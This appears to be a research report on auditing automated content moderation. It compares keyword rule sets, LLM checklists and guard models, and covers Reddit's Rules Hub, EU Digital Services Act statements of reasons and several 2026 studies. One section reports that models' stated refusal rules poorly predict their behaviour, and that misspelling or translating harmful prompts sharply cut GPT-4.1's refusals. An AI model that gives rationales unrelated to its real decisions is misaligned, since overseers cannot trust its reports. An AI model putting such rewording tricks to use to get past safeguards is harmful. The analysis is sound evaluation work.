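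Alipour and colleagues conclude that disputes among humans are intrinsically hard and that better models may not help much. Their measure, PVI, supports a narrower claim because it depends on the model used to calculate it. A stronger model, or one that can read the surrounding discussion, might find information that the model they used missed. The six models tested, which included GPT-5 Mini and Llama 8B, are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

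These logs can't be used to compare the accuracy of AutoModerator and a guard model, because the researchers chose the sample according to whether anyone had contradicted an earlier decision, and that choice largely determines how accurate a bot would look. The last action is also an imperfect standard, since it may reflect seniority or inattention. A fair comparison would need a random sample of new posts and fresh, blind judgements. The logs also end in November 2022 and come only from communities that chose to publish them, most of which are political or controversial.

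### An experiment with labels, rules and prompts

Wang and colleagues tested different methods on the same comments, but the people using them were not moderators. They recruited 37 people without programming experience, mostly undergraduates at two American universities. Each participant imagined being a YouTube creator whose videos on gun control had drawn many comments. The comments were real and came from three videos by a left-leaning news channel.

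Every participant first marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove", choosing to remove 35 on average. These labeled comments served as that person's test set. Participants then built a filter with each of three systems, in random order. They had 15 minutes per system, not counting time spent waiting for the computer.

With the first system, participants labelled more comments to train a simple statistical classifier. The program kept giving them the comments it classified with the least confidence.

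The second was a simplified AutoModerator. A rule could have two lists of phrases, both of which had to match, and one list of exceptions. A 2023 version of GPT-4 suggested similar phrases, and the program could also catch plurals, repeated letters and look-alike characters.

With the third system, participants described unwanted comments in their own words and could add examples. The same version of GPT-4 then applied each description to every comment.

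The table gives the average differences between the filters in percentage points.

| Comparison | Time | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus rules | 5 minutes | +3.1 | +27.7 | +15.5 |
| Prompts minus rules | 10 minutes | −1.6 | +27.0 | +13.3 |
| Prompts minus rules | 15 minutes | −2.3 | +23.2 | +10.5 |
| Prompts minus labels | 15 minutes | +7.4 | +20.5 | +14.1 |
| Rules minus labels | 15 minutes | +9.7 | −2.7 | +3.6 |

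Prompts caught many more of the unwanted comments than rules did, with recall 23 points higher and about the same precision. Their overall accuracy differed by only 0.1 points. If 35 of 100 comments are unwanted, the higher recall means that prompts caught about eight more of them. For accuracy to stay the same, prompts must also have removed about eight more acceptable comments. A creator who hates seeing abuse would accept that tradeoff, but one who worries about silencing people might not.

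Filters made with prompts reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average, while the recall of the rules was still rising when time ran out. The prompts' lead in F1 shrank by about a third between the fifth minute and the fifteenth. The experiment was too short to show whether the rules would have caught up, and moderators often work on their rules for years.

This experiment gave rule writers some help from a language model, but it doesn't test the method that CLIPPER and RuleChef use. The model suggested phrases, and the participants, who were beginners with 15 minutes each, decided what to do with them. Wang and colleagues prevented participants from asking the model for a full list of offensive words, because this would have mixed two of the methods they wanted to compare.

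### Trying to improve the filters

When participants used rules or prompts, precision levelled off or fell as they worked. They tended to add new categories of unwanted comments instead of narrowing existing ones, because narrowing took more thought.

The rules made it easy to find the cause of a mistake, because the system highlighted the phrase that triggered a removal. This helped when a participant had forgotten a spelling or a synonym, but not when the same word was abusive in one comment and harmless in another. One participant tried to ban personal attacks on organisations by combining a list of insults with a list of organisations, but a comment can contain both without attacking the organisation.

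Some of the published rules have obvious weaknesses. One matches comments that contain a party name, such as "Republicans", and one of the words "kill", "dead" or "violence", so it would remove "Republicans condemned the violence". Another lists whole phrases, including "Republicans are idiots", and would miss almost any other way of saying the same thing. Its author seems to have fitted the rule to comments they had already seen, as mySociety's model did with parliamentary motions.

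Participants who wrote prompts had less idea why their filters made mistakes. One filter removed "Jessica is the best", and its author could only guess that the model had classified the description as harmful. Another participant pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, and the model still let that comment through. Several participants could not get the model to separate mild insults from serious ones, or real threats from other uses of "shoot" and "kill".

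Many of them responded by making their prompts more like the other two methods. Some pasted in more and more examples. Others listed words, as in a prompt to remove texts that call people "stupid", "dumb" or "idiots", hoping that the model would recognise other spellings without also removing other insults. A current model would probably follow such instructions more closely than the GPT-4 of 2023, but a person would still have to decide which insults are mild and which are serious.

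### What people preferred

Wang and colleagues asked the 37 participants to rank the systems for real use and found no significant difference between any two, even though the prompts had higher recall. A sample this small could have missed a moderate preference.

Participants' choice of method depended on what they wanted to block. They found labelling easiest when they could recognise unwanted comments but couldn't define them, and they rated it less demanding and less frustrating than the other methods. They found prompts easiest for broad themes such as violence. Rules suited specific subjects, and one participant would have used them to avoid all mention of a distressing event such as a bombing.

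Some people chose rules for reasons unrelated to performance. One said, "I like rules more because I know what's going into them", but conceded that prompts caught more. Wang and colleagues expect knowing what goes into a rule to matter more to community moderators, who have to answer to their members for each removal. This is plausible but untested, since none of the participants had to answer to members during the experiment.

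Participants read an average of 53 comments while writing prompts, compared with 127 while writing rules and 133 while labeling. Accuracy scores don't measure this difference, but someone who wants a filter because abuse upsets them would benefit from reading 70 or 80 fewer comments from an angry political discussion. A language model that wrote the rules from a policy or existing labels could offer the same benefit.

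### Reddit's plan to replace keyword enforcement

Reddit is moving away from readable rules for enforcement. In August 2026 it announced a wider release of Rules Hub, in which a language model judges whether a post violates the intent of a community's rule. Moderators write the rule in ordinary language and choose whether a suspected violation goes to a reviewer or is removed automatically. They can first try a rule on older posts, as in ModSandbox. They can also review logs of how their rules are performing, according to a Reddit statement quoted by Social Media Today.

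Documented use is limited so far. Horne reports that moderators from more than 700 communities have tested Rules Hub, that newly created communities can use it, and that a broader release is planned for later in 2026. Reddit has more than 100,000 communities, so the test covered less than 1% of them. Reddit says the tool is not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. Neither these reports nor the announcement they describe includes an error rate, so it is unclear whether Rules Hub makes fewer mistakes than the rules it is meant to replace.

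The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) adds that Rules Hub and two other tools should eventually take over enforcement from AutoModerator, which will keep its other functions. One of these tools, Post & Comment Guidance, checks text before it appears. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes an earlier version, which Reddit tested in an experiment with 97,616 users in 33 communities. Moderators could, for instance, prevent users from submitting a post until it ended with a question mark.

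Checking drafts makes false alarms less harmful, because the writer can fix the text at once instead of appealing to a moderator. But it also lets a troll keep rewording an insult until it passes. Checking drafts is therefore safer for rules about format, where a user whose draft passes has usually done what the community wanted.

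## What makes a moderation decision auditable, in law and in practice

Someone who audits a removal, such as a regulator or a moderator handling an appeal, may want four things. *Repeatability* means the same post gets the same verdict on a second run. The *cause* is what in the post and the logic produced the verdict. A *policy link* connects that cause to a published rule, so the user can argue about whether the rule applies. *Edit prediction* means working out, before the logic is changed, which verdicts the change will alter.

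A classifier can provide one of these without the others. For example, a guard model with fixed weights may give the same verdict on the same input every time, even though nobody knows what caused it.

### One removed post in three systems

Suppose item 4 of a platform's policy reads, "Do not threaten anyone with physical harm. You may quote a threat to report it." A user posts this:

> My landlord texted "I'll hurt you" on Friday. Who do I report this to?

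The policy allows the post, but each of the following invented systems removes it. The first is a weighted rule set that removes any post that scores above zero.

```
+1.1  contains "hurt you"                      (item 4, threats)
+0.7  names a day or a time                    (item 4, threats)
-1.0  contains "said", "told me" or "wrote"    (item 4, quotations)
-1.5  always
```

The post scores 1.1 + 0.7 − 1.5, or 0.3, and anyone who has the text and the rules will get the same total. It gets this score because it contains the phrase "hurt you" together with "Friday". The notes in brackets link each rule to the policy and lead a reviewer to the mistake. The third rule should protect quotations, but its list lacks the word "texted".

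Adding "texted" to the list would lower the score to −0.7 and restore the post. A reader can also work out, without any test data, that the rules could then never remove a post containing "texted", because no post can score above 0.3 and the word would subtract 1.0. A real threat such as "I texted you twice, pay up or I'll hurt you on Friday" would stay up.

The checklist uses the small decision tree from the start of this report. A language model answered that the post mentions physical harm, that the harm is aimed at a person, and that the writer is not quoting someone else. A reviewer can see that the third answer was wrong and decided the case, but not why the model gave it. If the platform has stored the answers, it can calculate exactly how a change to the tree would affect past posts. If the platform rewords a question, it has to run the model again.

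The guard model labels the post "unsafe" under item 4, with the rationale that the post contains an explicit threat of physical harm. The rationale cites a relevant item and words that are in the post, but it does not mention the quotation, so a reviewer can't tell whether the model failed to recognise it or gave it too little weight. The operator could add a sentence about text messages to the policy, but would have to test the model to learn what the sentence changes.

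| | Rule set | Checklist with a tree | Guard model with a rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Yes | Only with the same model and settings | Only with the same model and settings |
| Cause | Yes | Which answers decided, but not why the model gave them | Not reliably |
| Policy link | If the author recorded one for each rule | If the author recorded one for each question | Cites an item, which may not be what produced the verdict |
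| Edit prediction | Yes, for any text | For changes to the tree, but not to the questions | Only by testing |

Repeatability takes some care even with the same model, since Mazza and Levi found reversals between runs. A rule set also needs some record-keeping, because a reviewer can repeat an old decision only if the platform has kept the rules in force that day.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

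The European Union's Digital Services Act sets duties for online services that moderate content. The table summarises the four most relevant articles, using the text the Council of the EU published when the law was adopted in 2022. Most small firms are exempt from Articles 15 and 20.

| Article | Applies to | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | All intermediary services | Describe moderation policies and tools in the terms of service, including algorithmic decision-making |
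| 15 | All intermediary services | Report every year on moderation, including the purposes, accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools |
| 17 | Hosting services | Give affected users a statement of reasons for each restriction |
| 20 | Online platforms | Accept free complaints for at least six months, and have qualified staff supervise the decisions on them |

A statement of reasons must describe the restriction, the facts the service relied on, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. It must also cite the law or contract term at issue and explain why the content breaks it. The statement must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", and the user must be able to use it to seek redress.

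None of these four articles requires logic that people can read. Article 14 calls for information about algorithmic decision-making, but not for the rules or weights. Article 15 calls for accuracy figures, which a platform can measure for a guard model just as it can for a rule set. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, points out that Article 17 does not stop an automated system from issuing the statement, and expects larger platforms to automate the process.

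The duty in Article 17 to state the facts that the service relied on is the closest thing to a requirement to disclose the true cause of a decision. A guard model's rationale might not satisfy this duty if the facts it gives did not produce the verdict. But the article does not specify how a platform should check this, and a user who receives a plausible rationale cannot check it.

A rule set makes the duty easier to meet. The platform in the example could automatically tell the user that it removed the post because it contained "hurt you" and named a day, which the platform treats as signs of a threat under item 4. The user could then reply that the words were the landlord's. One could argue that a platform with a rule set has to be this specific, since doing so takes no extra effort. A platform might answer that naming the phrase helps people evade the rule, which is also the dispute over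 publishing rules.

A classifier's readable logic matters less once a user complains. Under Article 20, the platform cannot decide complaints by automated means alone, and it must reverse a removal if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. A staff member can judge the complaint by reading the post and the policy, without knowing how the classifier works. The reviewer needs to know why the classifier made a mistake mainly to prevent the same mistake on other users' posts.

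The Act also exempts much of the content that rule sets handle best. Article 17 does not apply to deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which includes a good deal of spam. Husovec describes this exception as narrow, since it would not usually cover mass-produced war propaganda, for example. Platforms therefore owe explanations mostly for content such as harassment and hate speech, on which keyword rules are weakest.

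### What platforms write in their statements

Article 24 requires online platforms to send their statements, without personal data, to the European Commission's public database. *Automated Transparency* (2024) called this revolutionary compared with transparency reports and audits. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the documentation explains how the database's fields correspond to Article 17. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) analysed fields including automated detection, automated decisions, and the reason content was incompatible with the platform's terms.

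*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the 630 million statements that eight large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. That is about 3.4 million a day, so software must produce most of them. All eight platforms had problems with data quality, even though the Commission had just standardised the reporting rules. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that platforms mostly cited a violation of their terms without naming the provision. They also found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports, but described the same kind of actions as not fully automated in their database entries. An auditor who cannot tell whether a person or a program made a decision can hardly start to examine the program's logic.

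In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) closely read a much smaller sample of 25 statements from 25 platforms, including Reddit, Pinterest and Airbnb. Brandes checked each statement against ten questions that a useful record should answer. The table shows five of the questions.

| Question | Statements with a full answer |
|---|---|
| Who or what decided? | 25 |
| What restriction resulted, and for how long? | 25 |
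| Which rule applied, and how? | 7 |
| Can someone re-derive the decision? | 0 |
| Where can the user challenge it? | 0 |

In 18 of the 25 statements, no text explained why the item fell under the rule. The other seven counted as full answers, though they include reasons as thin as "Photo Quality Issue". Only one statement passed under a stricter reading, and it needed little detail to do so. It told a developer that the platform had removed a browser extension for requesting two named permissions that the extension did not use. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty".

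The 25 full answers to the first question show only that the platforms filled in the field. They may not have done so truthfully, and the conflicting figures on automation are a reason for doubt. The database has no field for ways to challenge a decision, and the statement sent to the user may contain them, so the last row is weaker evidence against the platforms than it appears. The sample is also small, and 23 of the statements come from a single day. A language model did the coding, and Brandes checked it.

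*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the database's poor design may explain some of the catch-all reasons platforms give. The study compared the database's categories with platforms' terms and found that the two partly cover different subjects. Some categories also overlap, so a platform may have several plausible choices for one provision. However, the study's classifier agreed only modestly with the one person who checked it.

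A rule set could fill in the missing explanation automatically, but only if the platform chose to publish the contents of its log. Unreadable classifiers can't be the only cause of vague statements, because a person who rejects a photo usually knows what is wrong with it.

### Policy quotations that follow the verdict

Platforms could also have language models write more specific reasons. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues tested this on Bluesky, a social network, in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026). They gave the platform's policy and a post to models that process text and images, and had the models choose a label. They then asked, in another message, for a short explanation and exact quotations from the policy. The models gave the quotations after choosing the label, so the quotations cannot have produced that choice, though they could still describe its cause correctly.

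The researchers examined the quotations for 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated. When two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, assigned the same label, they also tended to quote the same rules. The rank correlation between how often each model quoted each rule was 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order. When they assigned different labels, the correlation fell to 0.58. The quotations therefore fit the labels, but this would happen whether the quoted rules caused the labels or the models selected rules to suit labels they had already assigned.

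A researcher could separate these explanations by deleting the quoted rule from the policy and running the model again. If the label stayed the same, it did not depend on the rule. Majumdar and colleagues do not report this test, but they do report a related result. When they varied how much of the policy a model received, from bare label descriptions to detailed rules and principles, between 95% and 96% of its labels stayed the same. So for most posts, the model would have chosen the same label without the detailed rules, even if it later quoted one of them. Many of those posts were probably easy cases.

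People can dispute which policy clause applies to a post even when the quotation is accurate. Gemma 4 labelled a crude insult involving Christ as intolerant, treating it as an attack on Christians, while Qwen3.5 labelled it as rude because of the language. Two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision and which had quoted better support when the models disagreed. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.27 on the decisions and 0.25 on the quotations. Even a readable classifier cannot settle which clause applies if the people who apply the policy have not agreed on it.

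The Bluesky posts also test edit prediction for Llama Guard 4. On 1,000 random posts, it had an F1 of 0.14 with its own list of harms and 0.24 when Bluesky's policy replaced that list. Llama 4, the general-purpose model it was compared with, scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. Only 27 of the posts were violations, so the scores are imprecise, but they are further evidence that Llama Guard's verdicts do not reliably follow an edited policy.

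### Whether models follow the rules they state

An auditor might instead ask a model for its rules in advance and use them to predict its behaviour. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, tried this with chatbots' refusals, not with moderation of posts. For each of 45 categories of harm, four models answered five questions about when they would refuse a request. A judge model sorted the answers into types, such as an absolute rule with no exceptions or a conditional rule with stated exceptions. Mittal then gave the models test prompts in new conversations and calculated

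consistency = prompts where the behaviour matched the stated rule / prompts where the rule gave a prediction.

DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, described an absolute rule against religious proselytising. It then complied with all ten prompts in that category, including one for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism, so its consistency was zero.

| Model | Absolute rules, of 45 | No clear rule, of 45 | Consistency |
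|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 0 | 0.25 |

o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, was the most consistent but gave no usable rule for 13 categories, including hate speech. All four models had the same type of rule in only five categories, so an operator who replaces one model with another may also be replacing the policy.

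The scores are limited evidence about the stated rules. Mittal's method predicts a refusal for every clearly harmful prompt, whether the rule is absolute or conditional, and all the recorded violations came from those prompts. A model that refused all of them would have no violations, whatever rules it had stated. Much of the difference between the models reflects how often they refuse. Mittal notes that the questions may also have pushed the models towards absolute answers. Mittal calls the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, external, but it is one of the four models tested. A second judge agreed with it on 87% of the rule types, though. The models tested are also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

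The effect of rewording is stronger evidence that stated rules predict behaviour poorly. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the harmful prompts in their original form but only 23% after changes such as misspelling or translation. Nobody would expect this drop from a rule that mentions only the subject of a request.

A rule set would get a perfect score on such a test, because the stated rules are the program. But the test measures only whether a program follows its stated rules, so the earlier two-rule program for threats would also get a perfect score, although it misjudged most of its example sentences.

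### How much logic people can inspect

The advantage disappears if the rule set is too long to read. CLIPPER's rule sets usually had about a dozen rules or fewer, but FLAME's list has 100,000 phrases. Weighted rules are also harder to understand together than one at a time. Each rule can match or not, so twenty rules can give more than a million combinations.

Written policies can also be hard to read. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. At 240 words a minute, reading Meta's would take almost two hours. Policies for language models can be even harder to read. Willner and Chakrabarti acknowledge that their advice leads to repetitive documents that are laborious to write and maintain. When a guard model has an editable policy, both the model and the policy may therefore be unreadable.

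However, an auditor rarely needs to understand everything at once. To trace one removal, a reviewer needs only the rules that matched the post. Even in a long list, changing one rule can change the verdict only on texts that match its old or new version. Deleting one of FLAME's phrases, for example, can affect only messages that contain it. A moderator can run both versions of the list on last month's posts and read just the ones whose verdicts changed. A platform can run the same comparison with a guard model, with more computation, but the result doesn't guarantee which verdicts will change on next month's posts.

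Even a short rule set loses this advantage if a program relearns all the weights after the edit, as a new CLIPPER run would. Any verdict could then change, even on texts that the edited rule does not match.

No published experiment seems to have measured how many moderation rules a person can follow. A useful experiment would give moderators sets of 5, 20 and 100 rules and ask them to predict verdicts and the effects of an edit, and to find the cause of a mistake. Brandes also did not test whether people could use better records. The closest evidence is Wang and colleagues' experiment, where participants easily found the phrase behind a wrong removal but often could not write a rule that avoided the mistake.

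### Readable rules over unreadable scores

Bluesky's automated moderation of images illustrates two other objections. A commercial classifier called Hive gives each image 128 scores, and an open-source program called automod uses some of them to assign labels. According to Majumdar and colleagues, automod applies the self-harm label when Hive's self-harm score is at least 0.96, and the pornography label when the score for sexual activity is at least 0.90. Anyone can read these rules and predict that raising the self-harm threshold to 0.98 would affect only images that score between 0.96 and 0.98.

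But a readable rule can still be arbitrary. The published policy doesn't explain why the threshold is 0.96 rather than 0.90, or why "hurt you" has a weight of 1.1 in the example. These numbers come from data or someone's judgement, so an auditor can link a rule's subject to the policy but not the rule's exact strength.

Defenders of readable rules can reply that people can at least challenge a number they can see. An auditor with a set of labelled images could count the mistakes at thresholds of 0.90 and 0.96 and show that one works better. The auditor would need Hive's scores as well as the rule, and would still have to decide how many missed images are as bad as one false alarm.

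The other objection is that automod's rules are readable but don't explain how the classifier reaches its scores. A user whose holiday photo gets a self-harm score of 0.97 can't tell from the threshold what in the photo produced the score. The traces from xList-Hate and PL-Guard have the same gap.

Splitting a decision into parts still lets a platform test each part. In the landlord's case, moderators could collect 200 posts that the tree removed because the model found no quotation, and check that answer by hand. If it were wrong in 40 of them, they would know which question to repair, and they could send posts that depend on it to a person until they repaired it.
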